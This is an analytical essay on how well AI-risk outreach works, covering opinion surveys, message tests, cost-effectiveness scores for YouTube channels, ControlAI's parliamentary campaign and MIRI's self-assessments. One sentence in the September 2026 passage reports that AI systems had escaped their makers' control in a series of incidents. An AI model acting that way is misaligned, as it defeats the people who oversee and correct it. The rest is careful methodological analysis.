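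Trippenbach and colleagues looked for an effect in Google searches. Worldwide searches for "AI extinction" rose from a very low base to a peak in late May 2023, when the statement came out. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when newspapers reported the suicide of a 16-year-old who had confided in a chatbot. They admit that such data are volatile and may not predict lasting engagement. The data would also miss a minister who read about the statement without searching for it. Still, if the statement had started a popular movement, more people would probably have searched for the subject.

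### Belief without much worry

The audience for warnings about extinction already has opinions on the matter. In a 2023 survey of American adults by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, reported by Wilson, 67 per cent thought it at least moderately likely that AI would become more intelligent than people. Twenty-two per cent thought it at least moderately likely that AI would cause human extinction within 50 years, and 9 per cent thought so for the next ten years. Yet 72 per cent worried little or not at all about AI in daily life, and fewer than 10 per cent worried a lot.

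Wilson thinks that at least the 22 per cent should be worrying a lot, and that they have not realised what their own beliefs imply. This may be true of some of them, but people can sincerely expect something terrible within 50 years and seldom think about it, just as most people seldom think about their own deaths. They may also consider other dangers more pressing. When Rethink Priorities asked for the most likely cause of human extinction, 42 per cent of respondents chose nuclear war, 8 per cent a pandemic and 4 per cent AI.

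A belief that voters hold but rarely think about puts little pressure on lawmakers. In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation, where Trippenbach and Scala work, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries. Respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem. An organisation could convince many more people that AI might cause extinction and still have no effect on legislation if those people kept ranking AI near the bottom of their concerns.

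### Three minutes of reading

Wilson ran a pilot study to see whether a short text could make people more concerned. He assigned 100 Americans at random to read one of four texts, with 25 readers for each. Twenty were friends and family, and he recruited the other 80 through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. One text presented the opinions of worried experts, one explained that machines tend to interpret goals literally, one gave an analogy for superintelligence, and one told a story in which people gradually lose control of AI.

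Participants spent an average of three minutes on the whole task. Afterwards, 79 per cent said the text had made them more concerned about catastrophic risks, including 21 per cent who were much more concerned, while only 2 per cent became less concerned. Eighty-one per cent said it had made them more supportive of federal regulation.

These percentages probably exaggerate the effect. Wilson asked people whether the reading had changed their concern, rather than measuring it before and after, and he offered three answers for an increase but only one for a decrease. Anyone who wanted to be helpful could guess which answer he hoped for, and a fifth of his readers knew him. He also had no control group that read something unrelated and answered the same questions.

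The comparison between the four texts is better designed, because readers were randomly assigned to them. Wilson scored each answer from −1, for less concerned, to 3, for much more concerned. The story had the highest average, 1.88, and the text on literal goals had the lowest, 1.24. With so few readers, differences this large would occur about 18 per cent of the time even if all four texts worked equally well. Wilson describes an effect size of 0.228 as a moderate impact on concern, but this statistic, Cohen's *f*, measures how much the texts' results differed from one another, not how much reading them changed people's concern.

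The text on expert opinion scored 1.52, about average, although readers spent only 1 minute 37 seconds on it, compared with 4 minutes 11 seconds on the story. If a larger study found the same, citing expert opinion would be an efficient use of readers' time.

### An evening at Harvard

In March 2026, Soares spoke about the book at a public event at Harvard University. Greg Kestin, a physicist who teaches there, questioned him on stage and raised counterarguments, such as the possibility that language models are easier to align because they learn from human writing. The talk lasted about 13 minutes, the conversation 35 and the audience's questions another 13. Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience before and after.

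Of about 180 people present, 89 completed both surveys. They estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment if AI companies went largely unimpeded. The average estimate rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. Twenty-nine people raised their estimate, six lowered it and 54 did not change it. Agreement with the one-sentence statement of 2023 rose from 93 to 96 per cent, and strong agreement from 73 to 85 per cent.

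The newcomers moved most.

| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Attendees chose between ranges such as 40–60 and 60–80 per cent, and Kestin and Soares used the midpoint of each, so moving one range in the middle of the scale counts as a change of 20 points. The newcomers' average rise of 12 points is what would result if nine of the 15 each moved up one such range (9 × 20 / 15 = 12). Only two experts changed their answers, which is far too few to establish that experts found the case weaker.

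Like Gates's interviews, this suggests that newcomers can respond to the direct case without long preparation. But these newcomers were not typical, because they had chosen to attend a talk about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and the audience already put the risk at about 50 per cent before it began. AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5 per cent. *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* reports that 67 per cent of the audience at a public debate on the subject in June 2023 took the worried side in the first vote, which also suggests that such events attract people who are already worried.

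The speaker co-wrote the study, and his listeners may have felt some pressure to agree with him, even when answering anonymously. Forty people answered the first survey but not the second, and some of them may have left unconvinced. The table is also weakened because Kestin and Soares asked about earlier familiarity only after the event. People surprised by the talk might have decided that they had known little beforehand, which would make newcomers look more persuadable than they were.

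### From an opinion to an action

Both studies measured opinion within minutes. This makes the cause easier to identify, because hardly anything else can change a person's mind about AI during an hour in a lecture hall. But neither study shows what people thought a month later, when they may have forgotten the argument or heard a confident reply to it. The Harvard audience answered anonymously, so nobody could contact them again. About half of the researchers Gates interviewed in 2022 reported a lasting effect after five or six months, though each had spent most of an hour in private conversation.

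Even a lasting belief may not lead to action. A voter who becomes convinced that AI could kill everyone may have no idea what to do about it, or may expect a letter to Congress to achieve nothing. Writing to a representative also takes more time than saying, when asked, that one supports regulation.

A study of action would need many more people than either of these had. Suppose that 2 per cent of people who read an unrelated text would write to their representative within six months, compared with 3 per cent of those who read a warning about extinction. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this difference by the usual statistical standard, a researcher needs roughly

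16 × 0.025 × 0.975 / 0.01² = 3,900 people

in each group. Here 0.025 is the average of the two rates, 0.975 is the share who do not write, and 0.01 is the difference between the rates. Wilson paid $125.71 for 80 participants, or about $1.57 each. At that price, 7,800 people would cost about $12,000, though contacting them again after six months would cost more. An organisation with MIRI's outreach budget could afford such an experiment.

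### Extinction or jobs?

Trippenbach and colleagues argue that talking about extinction is the wrong way to win the public over. People avoid reminders of death and become defensive when they encounter them. They underestimate exponential growth, so a scenario of rapidly improving AI feels unrealistic to them. They also pay more attention to things they can connect with their own lives, which is hard to do with an AI takeover because nobody has experienced one. Trippenbach and colleagues base these claims on psychological research into other subjects, and acknowledge that they lack direct experimental evidence that it applies to AI.

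In October 2025 they surveyed 1,063 Americans to test 18 short messages, three for each of six themes. In each of 15 rounds, respondents saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and the least compelling as a reason to act, for example by signing a petition. Messages about jobs scored highest on average, followed by messages about children. Messages about extinction scored lowest overall and ranked last or second to last with most demographic groups, though people aged 18 to 24 ranked them fourth out of six.

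This method forces people to choose, so they cannot call everything important, but it also means the results show only how the messages compare. The extinction messages could have come last and still have made people more likely to act than no message at all, so the result is compatible with Wilson's and with the one from Harvard. An average can also hide a committed minority. A theme that has no effect on 95 per cent of people but turns 5 per cent into campaigners will come last in a test like this and may still be the best way to start a movement.

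No one in the study signed a petition or wrote to a politician. In Trippenbach and colleagues' own focus groups, people cared a great deal about jobs but rarely saw a political remedy, and they tended to think that retraining or protecting their position was their own responsibility. The winning theme could therefore worry people without creating political pressure, which is the complaint that Trippenbach and colleagues make about extinction. The themes also draw similar levels of stated concern. In the five-country survey, 57 per cent were concerned about AI's effect on jobs, while various polls have found about 60 per cent concerned about losing control of AI.

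Trippenbach and colleagues want to prevent catastrophe too. They hope that anger about present harms will produce general safeguards, such as safety tests before release, independent audits and legal liability for developers. A law passed over concerns about chatbots and suicide could create an inspectorate that later examines more dangerous systems. Their model is environmental policy, which grew out of separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy. They accept that the process might stop early, at age limits for chatbots or a symbolic ban.

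MIRI would consider stopping early a failure. An age limit would not prevent a company from training a superintelligence, and even a good audit system might only delay it. A campaign about jobs could win its supporters retraining schemes or a tax on automation, after which they would have little reason to continue. It is harder to persuade people with the direct message, but those who accept it want the policy that MIRI thinks necessary. This argument depends on MIRI's view that nothing short of a worldwide halt will work. Someone who thinks that testing and liability would remove much of the danger has good reason to prefer the message that gets those measures adopted sooner.

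Scott Alexander, reviewing the book on his blog Astral Codex Ten, noticed that each side believes its own message is also better public relations. Moderates think caution keeps them on good terms with governments and companies, while MIRI thinks people are tired of careful phrases and might respond to plain speech. Neither side has compared the two messages in an experiment that measured action or support for particular policies.

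MIRI has since begun to cover some ordinary concerns. Its communications team had grown from five people to 13 by March 2026, and MIRI started AI StopWatch, a daily news and commentary service that also covers jobs, privacy and robots. MIRI hopes that readers who come for these subjects will become more willing to consider its view of the long-term risks. It has not changed what it says about extinction, so it could help test this by tracking how many StopWatch readers go on to read about extinction.

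In September 2026, extinction became a major subject of public debate. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and warned of the danger. AI chief executives and more than a thousand employees called for a possible slowdown, and AI systems had escaped their makers' control in a series of incidents. MIRI announced that the global conversation on AI had begun. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence. The prediction that the public would not engage with the subject now looks too strong. But the people who forced it into the news were insiders with something to lose, and the incidents had given audiences a recent example of the danger, which Trippenbach and colleagues had said the extinction message lacked.

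## Measuring outreach by viewing time and by signatures

A donor who wants to fund warnings about AI has very few figures for comparing books, videos, newspaper articles and campaigns. Charities that hand out malaria nets publish estimates of what each dollar achieves, but almost no one had published such an estimate for AI safety when Abramovitch and Chen (2025) compared about ten channels and podcasts in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*. They started with video because viewing figures are easy to get, and hoped to extend the method to other media and eventually to research and lobbying.

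### The price of a minute

Their unit is the quality-adjusted viewer-minute (QAVM), a minute of viewing weighted by three judgements:

QAVM = views × video length × share watched × audience × fidelity × alignment

The first three terms give the minutes people spent watching. When a creator supplied no data, Abramovitch and Chen assumed that viewers watched about a third of each video. The audience weight is 1 for a person picked at random from the world's population, and higher for viewers with more influence, money or relevant talent. Most channels should have a weight between 1 and 10, but a video that only the American president watched might have a weight of a billion.

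Fidelity is how well a video gets an important message across, compared with the average video by Robert Miles, who has explained AI safety on YouTube for about ten years. If one minute of Miles's videos is worth two minutes of another channel's, that channel scores 0.5. Alignment is how well a video's message matches what the assessor wants viewers to hear, on a scale from −1 to 1. An assessor who most wants people to take up careers in AI safety, and values a call to pause AI development half as much, would give a video about a pause 0.5. A video urging companies to build AI as fast as possible would get −1.

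Dividing the total by the cost gives a channel's score. For Miles, Abramovitch and Chen estimated 31.6 million viewer-minutes and a cost of $1 million. His fidelity is 1 by definition, and they gave his audience a weight of 12. If his alignment is also 1, the score is

31,600,000 × 12 × 1 × 1 / 1,000,000 ≈ 379 QAVM per dollar

Miles's figure would fall to 126 with an audience weight of 4, which they gave to the animation channel Rational Animations, and to 32 with a weight of 1.

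They found that good channels produce roughly 150 to 300 QAVM per dollar, and compared this with buying people's attention directly. Paying people the average world income, about $6 an hour, to watch videos would buy 10 minutes per dollar. A 15-second view of a YouTube advertisement costs about 3 cents, so a dollar buys about 8 minutes. A 30-second advertisement at the 2025 Super Bowl cost $8 million and reached about 120 million Americans, which is also about 8 minutes per dollar, or 24 if each viewer counts as three average people.

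The channels look 20 to 40 times better than YouTube advertising, but much of the difference can come from the weights. Before weighting, Miles's channel provided 32 minutes per dollar, only four times as many as an advertisement. Some extra weight is reasonable, because a person who chooses a video about AI safety is probably more interested than one sitting through an advertisement, but it is a guess whether that person's minutes should count twice as much or 12 times as much. The comparison also leaves out the cost of making the advertisement, which makes advertising look better than it is.

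### Eighteen, 120 or 389

The creators soon disputed their scores. Michaël Trazzi, who interviews AI researchers and posts short clips on TikTok, calculated that his TikTok score should be 389 rather than 18. He said the estimate of his viewing time was too low by about a factor of ten, and that his cost was $8,000 (four weeks of work at $2,000 a week) rather than $24,000.

Abramovitch was willing to correct the viewing data but refused to lower the cost. Trazzi had been posting for about 13 weeks, and Abramovitch thought the right figure was $26,000, including the weeks without pay. If unpaid weeks were left out, creators could raise their scores by not paying themselves for a while. Even someone who never intends to ask for money could have spent the time on something else. Counting unpaid weeks is therefore a sound rule. With Trazzi's viewing figures, using Abramovitch's cost lowers the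 score from 389 to about 120 (389 × 8/26).

Trazzi also thought Abramovitch and Chen had weighted his TikTok clips too low. They had given the clips a combined weight of 0.1, and he thought it should be about 1, which would multiply any of these scores by ten. He had first proposed 2, but halved it after another reader doubted that people scrolling through TikTok absorb much. Abramovitch had invited readers to enter their own weights in the spreadsheet. He noticed that creators generally wanted him to use whichever method gave them better numbers.

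Miles had corrections too. His channel's total viewing time was 46.4 million minutes, and his videos for Computerphile, a computer-science channel, added an estimated 97 million. He thought his grants came to only about $300,000. With the same audience weight, these figures would raise his score from 379 to more than 5,700. But Chen replied that the $1 million probably included the value of Miles's unpaid time, and Computerphile must have had production costs too. At a cost of $1 million, the new viewing figures give a score of about 1,700.

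The audience weight of 12 came from informal conversations. Abramovitch asked about 50 people which AI-safety YouTubers they watched or liked, and all of them mentioned Miles first. Three said that they worked in AI safety because of his videos. Trazzi objected that people were bound to remember Miles because he was the earliest AI-safety YouTuber and one of the few to show his face. The three careers may matter more than the millions of minutes of viewing. Assuming they would not have happened without the videos, each cost about $333,000 at Abramovitch's estimate of the total cost, or about $33,000 if there were 30 such careers rather than three. Nobody has counted how many there were, although an organisation could try by asking people in the field how they first came across AI safety.

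Income from sponsors causes a different problem. Abramovitch and Chen subtracted it from the cost, reasoning that earning money shows that people want the content. *Cognitive Revolution*, an interview podcast, cost an estimated $750,000 over two years and earned $500,000, so they divided its weighted viewing by $250,000. If it had earned $700,000, the same viewing would have scored five times as high. Abramovitch admitted that the podcast somewhat broke his formula. A donor would also want to know what the next donation would buy, and a podcast that already covers its own costs may not need more donations.

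A score for existing channels also doesn't help much in deciding whether to start another. One reader pointed out that an assessment of video as a whole would have to include the channels that collapsed or never found an audience.

### Is the sixtieth minute worth as much as the first?

The formula gives every minute of a video the same value. An hour watched by 4 million people (240 million minutes) therefore scores higher than two minutes watched by 100 million people (200 million minutes). Jeff Kaufman, a reader, would have preferred the two minutes, because people tend to put the most important things first. Abramovitch was unsure which of those two he would choose, but he would take an hour with 5 or 6 million people over two minutes with 100 million. He asked when anyone had last taken action because of a video that lasted a minute or less.

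The ranking changed when another reader, Michael Dickens, counted views per dollar instead of minutes. Trazzi's TikTok clips came first with 217 views per dollar, while Miles had 7.

Drew Spartz, who makes the channel AI Species, suggested using advertisers' prices as a measure of influence. He estimated that a view of a short clip is worth 10 to 100 times less to advertisers than a view of a longer video, because makers of short clips find it very hard to get their viewers to do anything. But the price does not rise in proportion to length. Spartz earned about $7 per thousand views on a 40-minute video and $4 on a 10-minute one. Advertisers also pay to reach people who will buy things, and viewers who readily buy headphones may not be willing to change careers.

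### Counting what viewers do

One reader compared viewer-minutes to a count of malaria nets delivered, when donors want to know how many cases the nets prevented. To address this, Trazzi proposed multiplying the weighted views by the share of viewers who take the action requested in the video.

Trazzi's example was Siliconversations, a fairly small channel that made a video about emailing politicians with a tool from the campaign group ControlAI. The video had at most 80,000 views and led to at least 2,000 emails, or at least one for every 40 views. Rational Animations also made a video with ControlAI. It had about 1.4 million views, but Trazzi heard from the people involved that it produced far fewer emails. Even 2,000 emails would have been only one for every 700 views. Trazzi attributed the difference to persistence, because the whole Siliconversations video was about sending the email.

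Counting actions deals with the most serious fault in QAVM, but the actions have to be comparable. An email takes a minute while a change of career may take years, so a creator can raise the rate by asking for something easier. Trazzi accepted that the larger video might later lead people to do useful things that nobody would connect with it.

AI in Context, a channel that the careers organisation 80,000 Hours started in 2025, shows both the promise of video and how little can be learned from viewing figures. Its first long video presented *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress. The team expected 15,000 to 50,000 views, but by December it had 8.9 million, and people had watched for 1.4 million hours. The second, about Elon Musk's chatbot Grok calling itself MechaHitler, had 2.7 million views and 419,000 hours of viewing. Including staff time, the first cost about $160,000 and the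 second about $174,000. Before any weighting, the first gained 525 minutes of viewing per dollar and the second 144.

The same team, working in the same style and for about the same money, therefore got more than three times as much viewing time from its first video as from the other, although the first had also been out three months longer. Chana Messinger, who worked on the channel, had warned readers of Abramovitch and Chen to expect later videos to do less well than the first. 80,000 Hours had also promoted the first video in a newsletter to about 500,000 people, which is help that most new channels lack.

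The team roughly guessed that an hour of viewing is worth between a third and a three-hundredth of an hour spent reading the 80,000 Hours website. On that estimate, the first video cost between about 34 cents and $34 for the equivalent of an hour of reading. The team considered even the higher figure reasonable compared with its organisation's other programmes. But it had no good data on who was watching or whether they behaved differently afterwards, and it had not yet decided what it wanted them to do.

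### Why ControlAI asks for signatures

ControlAI's British subscribers had sent politicians more than 10,000 emails by May 2026. ControlAI estimates that these emails alone persuaded between five and ten parliamentarians to sign its campaign statement (lgonza and a co-author, 2026), or about one for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails. At that rate, the 2,000 emails from the Siliconversations video would have produced one or two signatures.

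Most of the signatures came instead from ControlAI staff, who spend their time contacting politicians directly. ControlAI is not a research body, and it wants governments to prohibit superintelligence. Its staff write to parliamentarians they have never met, keep writing if nobody answers, and offer a 45-minute briefing. They start with the 2023 statement on extinction risk and its signatories, then ask the politician to support ControlAI's own statement in public.

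According to *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez, 2025), the reason for asking for signatures is that British politicians are polite, and hardly any will tell a visitor that the meeting was a waste of time. García Martínez, who gave the briefings, therefore paid more attention to what politicians did, such as introducing a colleague, sponsoring an event in Parliament or signing.

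Some invented figures illustrate how much better a signature is than praise as evidence that a politician is convinced. Suppose a quarter of politicians leave the briefing convinced. If 95 per cent of the convinced and 90 per cent of the rest call it valuable, the chance that a politician who calls it valuable is convinced is 26 per cent, barely above the original 25. If 60 per cent of the convinced sign but only 10 per cent of the rest do, the chance that a politician who signs is convinced is 67 per cent.

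How much a signature shows also depends on the text. ControlAI's statement reports that Nobel laureates, scientists and company heads consider reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. It praises specialised AI, warns that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security", and calls on the government to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful systems. Several politicians and their staff had told ControlAI that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction", so signing took some courage. But signatories do not endorse a ban on superintelligence or any particular bill. ControlAI raised the case for a ban with its supporters later, and the number of signatures does not show how many of them agree.

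### From one in three to 125

Between late 2024 and mid-May 2025, García Martínez briefed more than 70 members of the House of Commons, the House of Lords and the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures, and one in three signed. *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez, 2026) reports that by February 2026 there had been 140 introductory briefings and the campaign had more than 100 supporters.

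The first ten supporters were the hardest to win, because each risked standing alone. The total then rose steadily to between 40 and 50, after which supporters began introducing their colleagues and growth sped up. A politician who sees 80 trusted colleagues on the list takes little risk by joining them, so a late signature is weaker evidence than an early one that a briefing changed someone's mind. A late signature may still result from ControlAI's work, because the list would not exist without that work.

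By 5 May 2026, 125 parliamentarians had signed, 93 of them at Westminster. lgonza and the co-author count 16 months of work by about three staff, which makes roughly 94 signatures a year, or 31 per staff member. García Martínez dates the first briefings and requests for support to September 2024, three months earlier than they do. Counting from then gives about 75 signatures a year, or 25 per staff member.

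They also report that 48.5 per cent of politicians signed after a meeting, excluding those who already supported the campaign and those who signed without meeting ControlAI. ControlAI had held a little over 160 meetings, so even if each had been with a different politician, this rate would account for only about 78 of the 125 signatures. The rest must have come in other ways, such as by email or through colleagues. The rise from one in three to nearly one in two may mean that the briefings improved, but a longer list of supporters and a more prominent subject would have had the same effect. The two rates may also cover different groups of people.

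Everyone counted in these figures had agreed to meet a group that campaigns about AI. Some of them might have spoken out anyway, and García Martínez says that the spread of harms such as sexualised deepfakes and the visible speed of AI progress also contributed to their interest. lgonza and the co-author acknowledge this problem but are confident that ControlAI was the main cause, because they found no group of lawmakers in other countries who had acknowledged the risk of extinction in this way. That is decent evidence, but Britain also differed in that its government had hosted an international summit on AI safety and had already promised binding regulation.

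ControlAI could have tested its effect quite cheaply by contacting the roughly 1,700 parliamentarians in the four legislatures in random order. After six months, it could have searched the official record of debates, which is easy to do, and compared how often superintelligence was mentioned by those it had invited and by those still waiting. Supporters who recruited colleagues from the waiting group would have made the effect look smaller than it was, but the comparison would have been informative in the first few months because there were few supporters then.

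### Eight other campaigns

Without such an experiment, lgonza and their co-author compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns, chosen for variety in method, size and political setting. All eight are well known and fairly successful. Two sought pledges from voters or local councillors, so their totals are not comparable. For the other campaigns, the last column of the table shows the total per year per staff member who worked on Parliament.

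| Campaign | Parliamentarians | Period | Staff on Parliament | Per staff member per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 125 | 16 months | 3 | 31 |
| Zero Hour (climate and nature) | 246 | 5.5 years | 1–2 | 22–45 |
| People's Pledge (EU referendum) | 87 | 1 year | 3–5 | 17–29 |
| Net Zero Scrutiny Group | 50 | 3 years | 0.5–2 | 8–33 |
| The Big Ask (climate law) | 412 | 3.5 years | 10–20 | 6–12 |
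| Conservative Environment Network | 130 at its peak | 15 years | 3–5 | 2–3 |
| Results UK (international development) | 375 | 40 years | 6–8 | 1–2 |

ControlAI has clearly gained parliamentarians quickly, and only the People's Pledge and the Big Ask matched or exceeded its yearly rate. The claim that it used its staff more efficiently than Zero Hour is much weaker. Zero Hour did better per person than ControlAI if it had one person working on Parliament, but worse if it had two. The claim also depends on counting only three of ControlAI's 9 to 15 employees, although the others presumably helped, for example by running the email tool and dealing with the press. When all staff are counted, ControlAI gained 6 to 10 parliamentarians a year per employee, compared with 15 to 22 for the People's Pledge.

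The figures for the two oldest groups mean very little. Results UK counts the members of the parliamentary groups it supports, and dividing that number by 40 years leaves out everyone who has joined and left since 1986.

The campaigns also asked for very different things. The 412 MPs who supported the Big Ask signed an early day motion, a proposal that Parliament rarely debates. mySociety, a charity that helps people follow what MPs do, compares these motions to an internal petition service. The Conservative Environment Network asked MPs only to accept some broad principles. By contrast, Zero Hour asked politicians to support a particular bill, which arguably commits them to more than ControlAI's statement does, but lgonza and the co-author rate both demands as high.

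They also argue that ControlAI started without advantages that the others enjoyed, such as founders with parliamentary connections, celebrity supporters or favourable public opinion. It had no contacts in Parliament, but its staff went into meetings with a YouGov poll, which ControlAI had helped to run, in which 79 per cent of the British public wanted an AI regulator and 87 per cent wanted developers to prove that their systems were safe before release. The staff also had the 2023 statement, signed by some of the most famous people in the field, so ControlAI began with more outside authority to draw on than most new campaigns have.

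Both writers belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that works with ControlAI and that some ControlAI staff helped to found. They took much of their data from ControlAI and let it comment on a draft. They disclosed all of this, listed the weaknesses of their method and asked for criticism, so readers can check their reasoning. Their ties are still a good reason for caution about their judgements, such as which campaigns to include and how demanding each request was. They conclude that funding ControlAI is among the most cost-effective ways to reduce the risk of extinction from superintelligence. But they compared staff and signatures rather than money, and did not compare ControlAI with research or quieter policy work. A commenter on *The spectre haunting the AI safety community* thought it was still unclear whether ControlAI's approach achieved more than supporting Britain's AI Security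 Institute and better testing of AI systems.

### What happened to the shutdown amendment

The Big Ask led to the Climate Change Act of 2008. Zero Hour has about twice as many supporters in Parliament as ControlAI, but the comparison lists no law that it led to. Support can also shrink at an election. In 2024, the number of MPs in the Conservative Environment Network fell from more than 130 to 49.

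ControlAI's supporters are mostly backbenchers, whom the government can ignore. lgonza and their co-author found records of at least 530 meetings about AI between ministers and the industry or its allies from late 2024 to the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI. ControlAI did better in Parliament, where the House of Lords held two debates on superintelligence in January 2026.

ControlAI came closest to a law with an amendment called NC12. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP and ControlAI supporter, drafted it with the group's help and proposed it in March 2026 as an addition to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. It would have allowed ministers to take powers to shut down data centres or AI systems in an emergency that threatened large-scale harm. It would also have required data-centre operators to install the necessary equipment and hold regular exercises, and ministers to report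 every six months on the possible causes of such emergencies, including superintelligent AI.

The UK Parliament's *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (2026) lists 11 other MPs as sponsors, from Labour, the Conservatives and Plaid Cymru, as well as one independent. The proposal attracted press coverage, but Computer Weekly reported that the government had not endorsed it.

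The Commons debated the amendments on 16 June. The official record, republished by Westminster Brief (2026), lists NC12 among many new clauses grouped for a single debate. According to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), MPs voted on only three proposals that day, and NC12 was not among them. MPs rejected all three, and the Bill then passed to the Lords without a vote.

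NC12 would almost certainly have lost a vote. About 46 of ControlAI's signatories sat in the Commons, and the least popular of the three defeated proposals, on Britain's dependence on foreign technology, lost by 77 votes to 255.

When the Lords first debated the Bill on 14 July, the Earl of Effingham, speaking for the opposition, said that artificial intelligence did not appear to feature in it. According to Westminster Brief, the minister described emergency powers to direct regulators and essential services when national security is under threat, but her examples were directions to follow new guidance and to remove an intruder from a network. UK Parliament's list of Lords amendments includes one from Baroness Kidron and Lord Clement-Jones that is much narrower than NC12. They wanted to find out whether the Bill's rules for digital services covered generative AI.

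## Assessing outreach by testimony and judgement

ControlAI can at least count signatures, but most small organisations that try to influence researchers or the public have nothing so definite to count and can't afford a controlled study. They rely on what people tell them and on their own judgement. Muehlhauser did this in his review of MIRI's work for 2013. He said at the start that the review would be mostly qualitative, because MIRI had not found any numbers that were reasonably good measures of what it cared about.

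### Five goals and one clear success

In February 2014 Muehlhauser reviewed the papers, analyses and interviews that MIRI had published the year before, many of them meant to interest researchers. He judged the work against five goals, but said he could offer only "subjective, qualitative impressions", based on his own reasoning and a few conversations with people who followed MIRI's research closely. He had first shown them a nearly complete draft of his account of the work.

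| Goal | Muehlhauser's verdict |
|---|---|
| Test MIRI's assumptions and understand people who might disagree | Weak confirmation of some assumptions, or small steps towards a good test |
| Learn things that bear on strategy | Only small changes of view |
| Make it easier for other researchers to contribute | No good sense yet, since such effects usually take several years |
| Build relationships with researchers who might help later | Yes, through many of the interviews |
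| Explain single parts of MIRI's case | No good measure, but frequent comments that a post was clarifying |

At the top of the post, Muehlhauser wrote that the work had largely achieved its goals. His separate verdicts are much less positive, and only the fourth is a clear yes.

The evidence for the other four was thin. A computer scientist whom MIRI interviewed agreed with one of its posts about mathematical proof and security, which weakly confirmed an assumption. Muehlhauser thought it might take as much work as ten doctoral theses to double the odds on a single strategic question, moving someone from 50 to 67 per cent confidence. He expected MIRI's work to help other researchers because research in other fields usually does. His example was a MIRI paper that made possible a later study of progress in algorithms, but MIRI had to commission that study itself.

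His evidence for the fifth goal was compliments and links. GiveWell and 80,000 Hours had both linked to a MIRI post about combining different models when explaining their own research. A link is better evidence than a compliment, because an organisation is unlikely to build on a post just to be polite. These links show that both groups found a post on method useful, but they could have done so without agreeing with MIRI about AI.

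### The survey that MIRI planned

To get better evidence, Muehlhauser suggested surveying some of the people MIRI hoped to influence about how its research had affected them. In his outreach review less than three weeks earlier, he had said that MIRI was gathering much more information about the effects of its outreach and would need several months to finish.

MIRI does not appear to have published the results of either project, and its annual review of 2014 does not include them. In that review, MIRI assessed its output instead, and found that the amount of outreach closely matched its plans apart from a delayed ebook. MIRI may have collected the data and kept them private, or lost interest as it cut its outreach.

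The question came up again in the summer of 2015, when two readers asked how a non-specialist could tell whether MIRI was any good. One, a trader called Maxwell Fritz, said people like him needed to see support from impressive experts with no ties to the organisation. In reply, *Assessing our past and potential impact* (2015) pointed to MIRI's publications and to the prominence of its ideas, giving the example that the leading AI textbook cited Yudkowsky. It said that donors who wanted a detailed independent assessment would probably have to wait a year or two for academics to respond, and that MIRI was still looking into ways of asking outside researchers for public feedback.

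MIRI also named Bostrom, Tegmark, Russell and Tallinn as broadly supportive. These were impressive supporters, but all four were MIRI's advisers, as it disclosed. Peer review was more independent. MIRI had published seven peer-reviewed papers since early 2014, but journals and conferences had more than once rejected its work as interesting but too strangely motivated, so it had begun to submit versions with less about AI. Reviewers who accept such a paper vouch for its mathematics, but they have not judged whether the work will make AI safer, which is what a donor wants to know.

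People outside MIRI also proposed a survey. In a discussion of one proposal, *Let's conduct a survey on the quality of MIRI's work*, a commenter wanted everyone to agree beforehand on which results would show that MIRI was doing well or badly, so that its supporters and critics couldn't both cite the same answers as support for their views.

In a survey much like the one Muehlhauser had in mind, 80,000 Hours (2014) asked its users whether engaging with it had caused them to change their career plans significantly, and told them to be brutally honest. Sixty-six said yes and 139 said no. 80,000 Hours also asked what they had planned before and what they planned now, so its staff could discard a yes that came with no real change. The staff warned that their own judgements were liable to bias. *We've caused 188 significant plan changes* (80,000 Hours, 2015) reports that 85 of 218 people said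 yes in the following round.

A survey can overstate an organisation's effect on its users' careers if the people it influenced are more likely to reply. Suppose an organisation has 1,000 users and has changed the career plans of 100. Sixty per cent of those 100 answer its survey out of gratitude, compared with 15 per cent of the other 900. The organisation receives 60 replies reporting a change and 135 reporting none, so 31 per cent of its respondents report a change when the true figure among users is 10 per cent. Michael, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, tried to reduce this problem in *Please take a survey on the quality impact of things I've written* by jokingly warning readers with nothing nice to say that staying silent would bias his results.

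### Tracing helpers back to their first contact

MIRI's main evidence for the value of Yudkowsky's novel came from tracing how people first became involved. When Muehlhauser noticed someone donating or doing useful research for the first time, he asked how they had become involved and followed the story back to their earliest contact with someone at MIRI, a close friend of MIRI, or something either had produced. He then compared how often each starting point came up.

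The method takes little more than a conversation, and it can uncover links that no website counter would record, such as one between a story and a donation its reader made three years later. But because it starts with the people who helped, it favours channels with large audiences.

| | Channel A | Channel B |
|---|---|---|
| People reached | 100,000 | 200 |
| Donors | 20 | 4 |
| Share of all traced donors | 83% | 17% |
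| Share of the audience who donate | 0.02% | 2% |

A reviewer who asks all 24 donors will hear about A five times as often as B, and may decide to put more money into A, even though a person reached through B is 100 times as likely to donate as one reached through A. Which is the better investment depends on cost. If A cost $50,000 and B cost $1,000, each donor cost $2,500 through A and $250 through B. But if A is an old web page that costs $1,000 a year to keep online, its donors cost only $50 each. The reviewer needs to know the size of each audience and the cost of reaching it, and can't learn either from tracing.

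Muehlhauser's version had another bias, because he was looking for a starting point among MIRI and its friends. If a student became interested in machine intelligence on a university course, searched for more to read and found the Sequences, he would credit the Sequences, even though she first became interested through the course.

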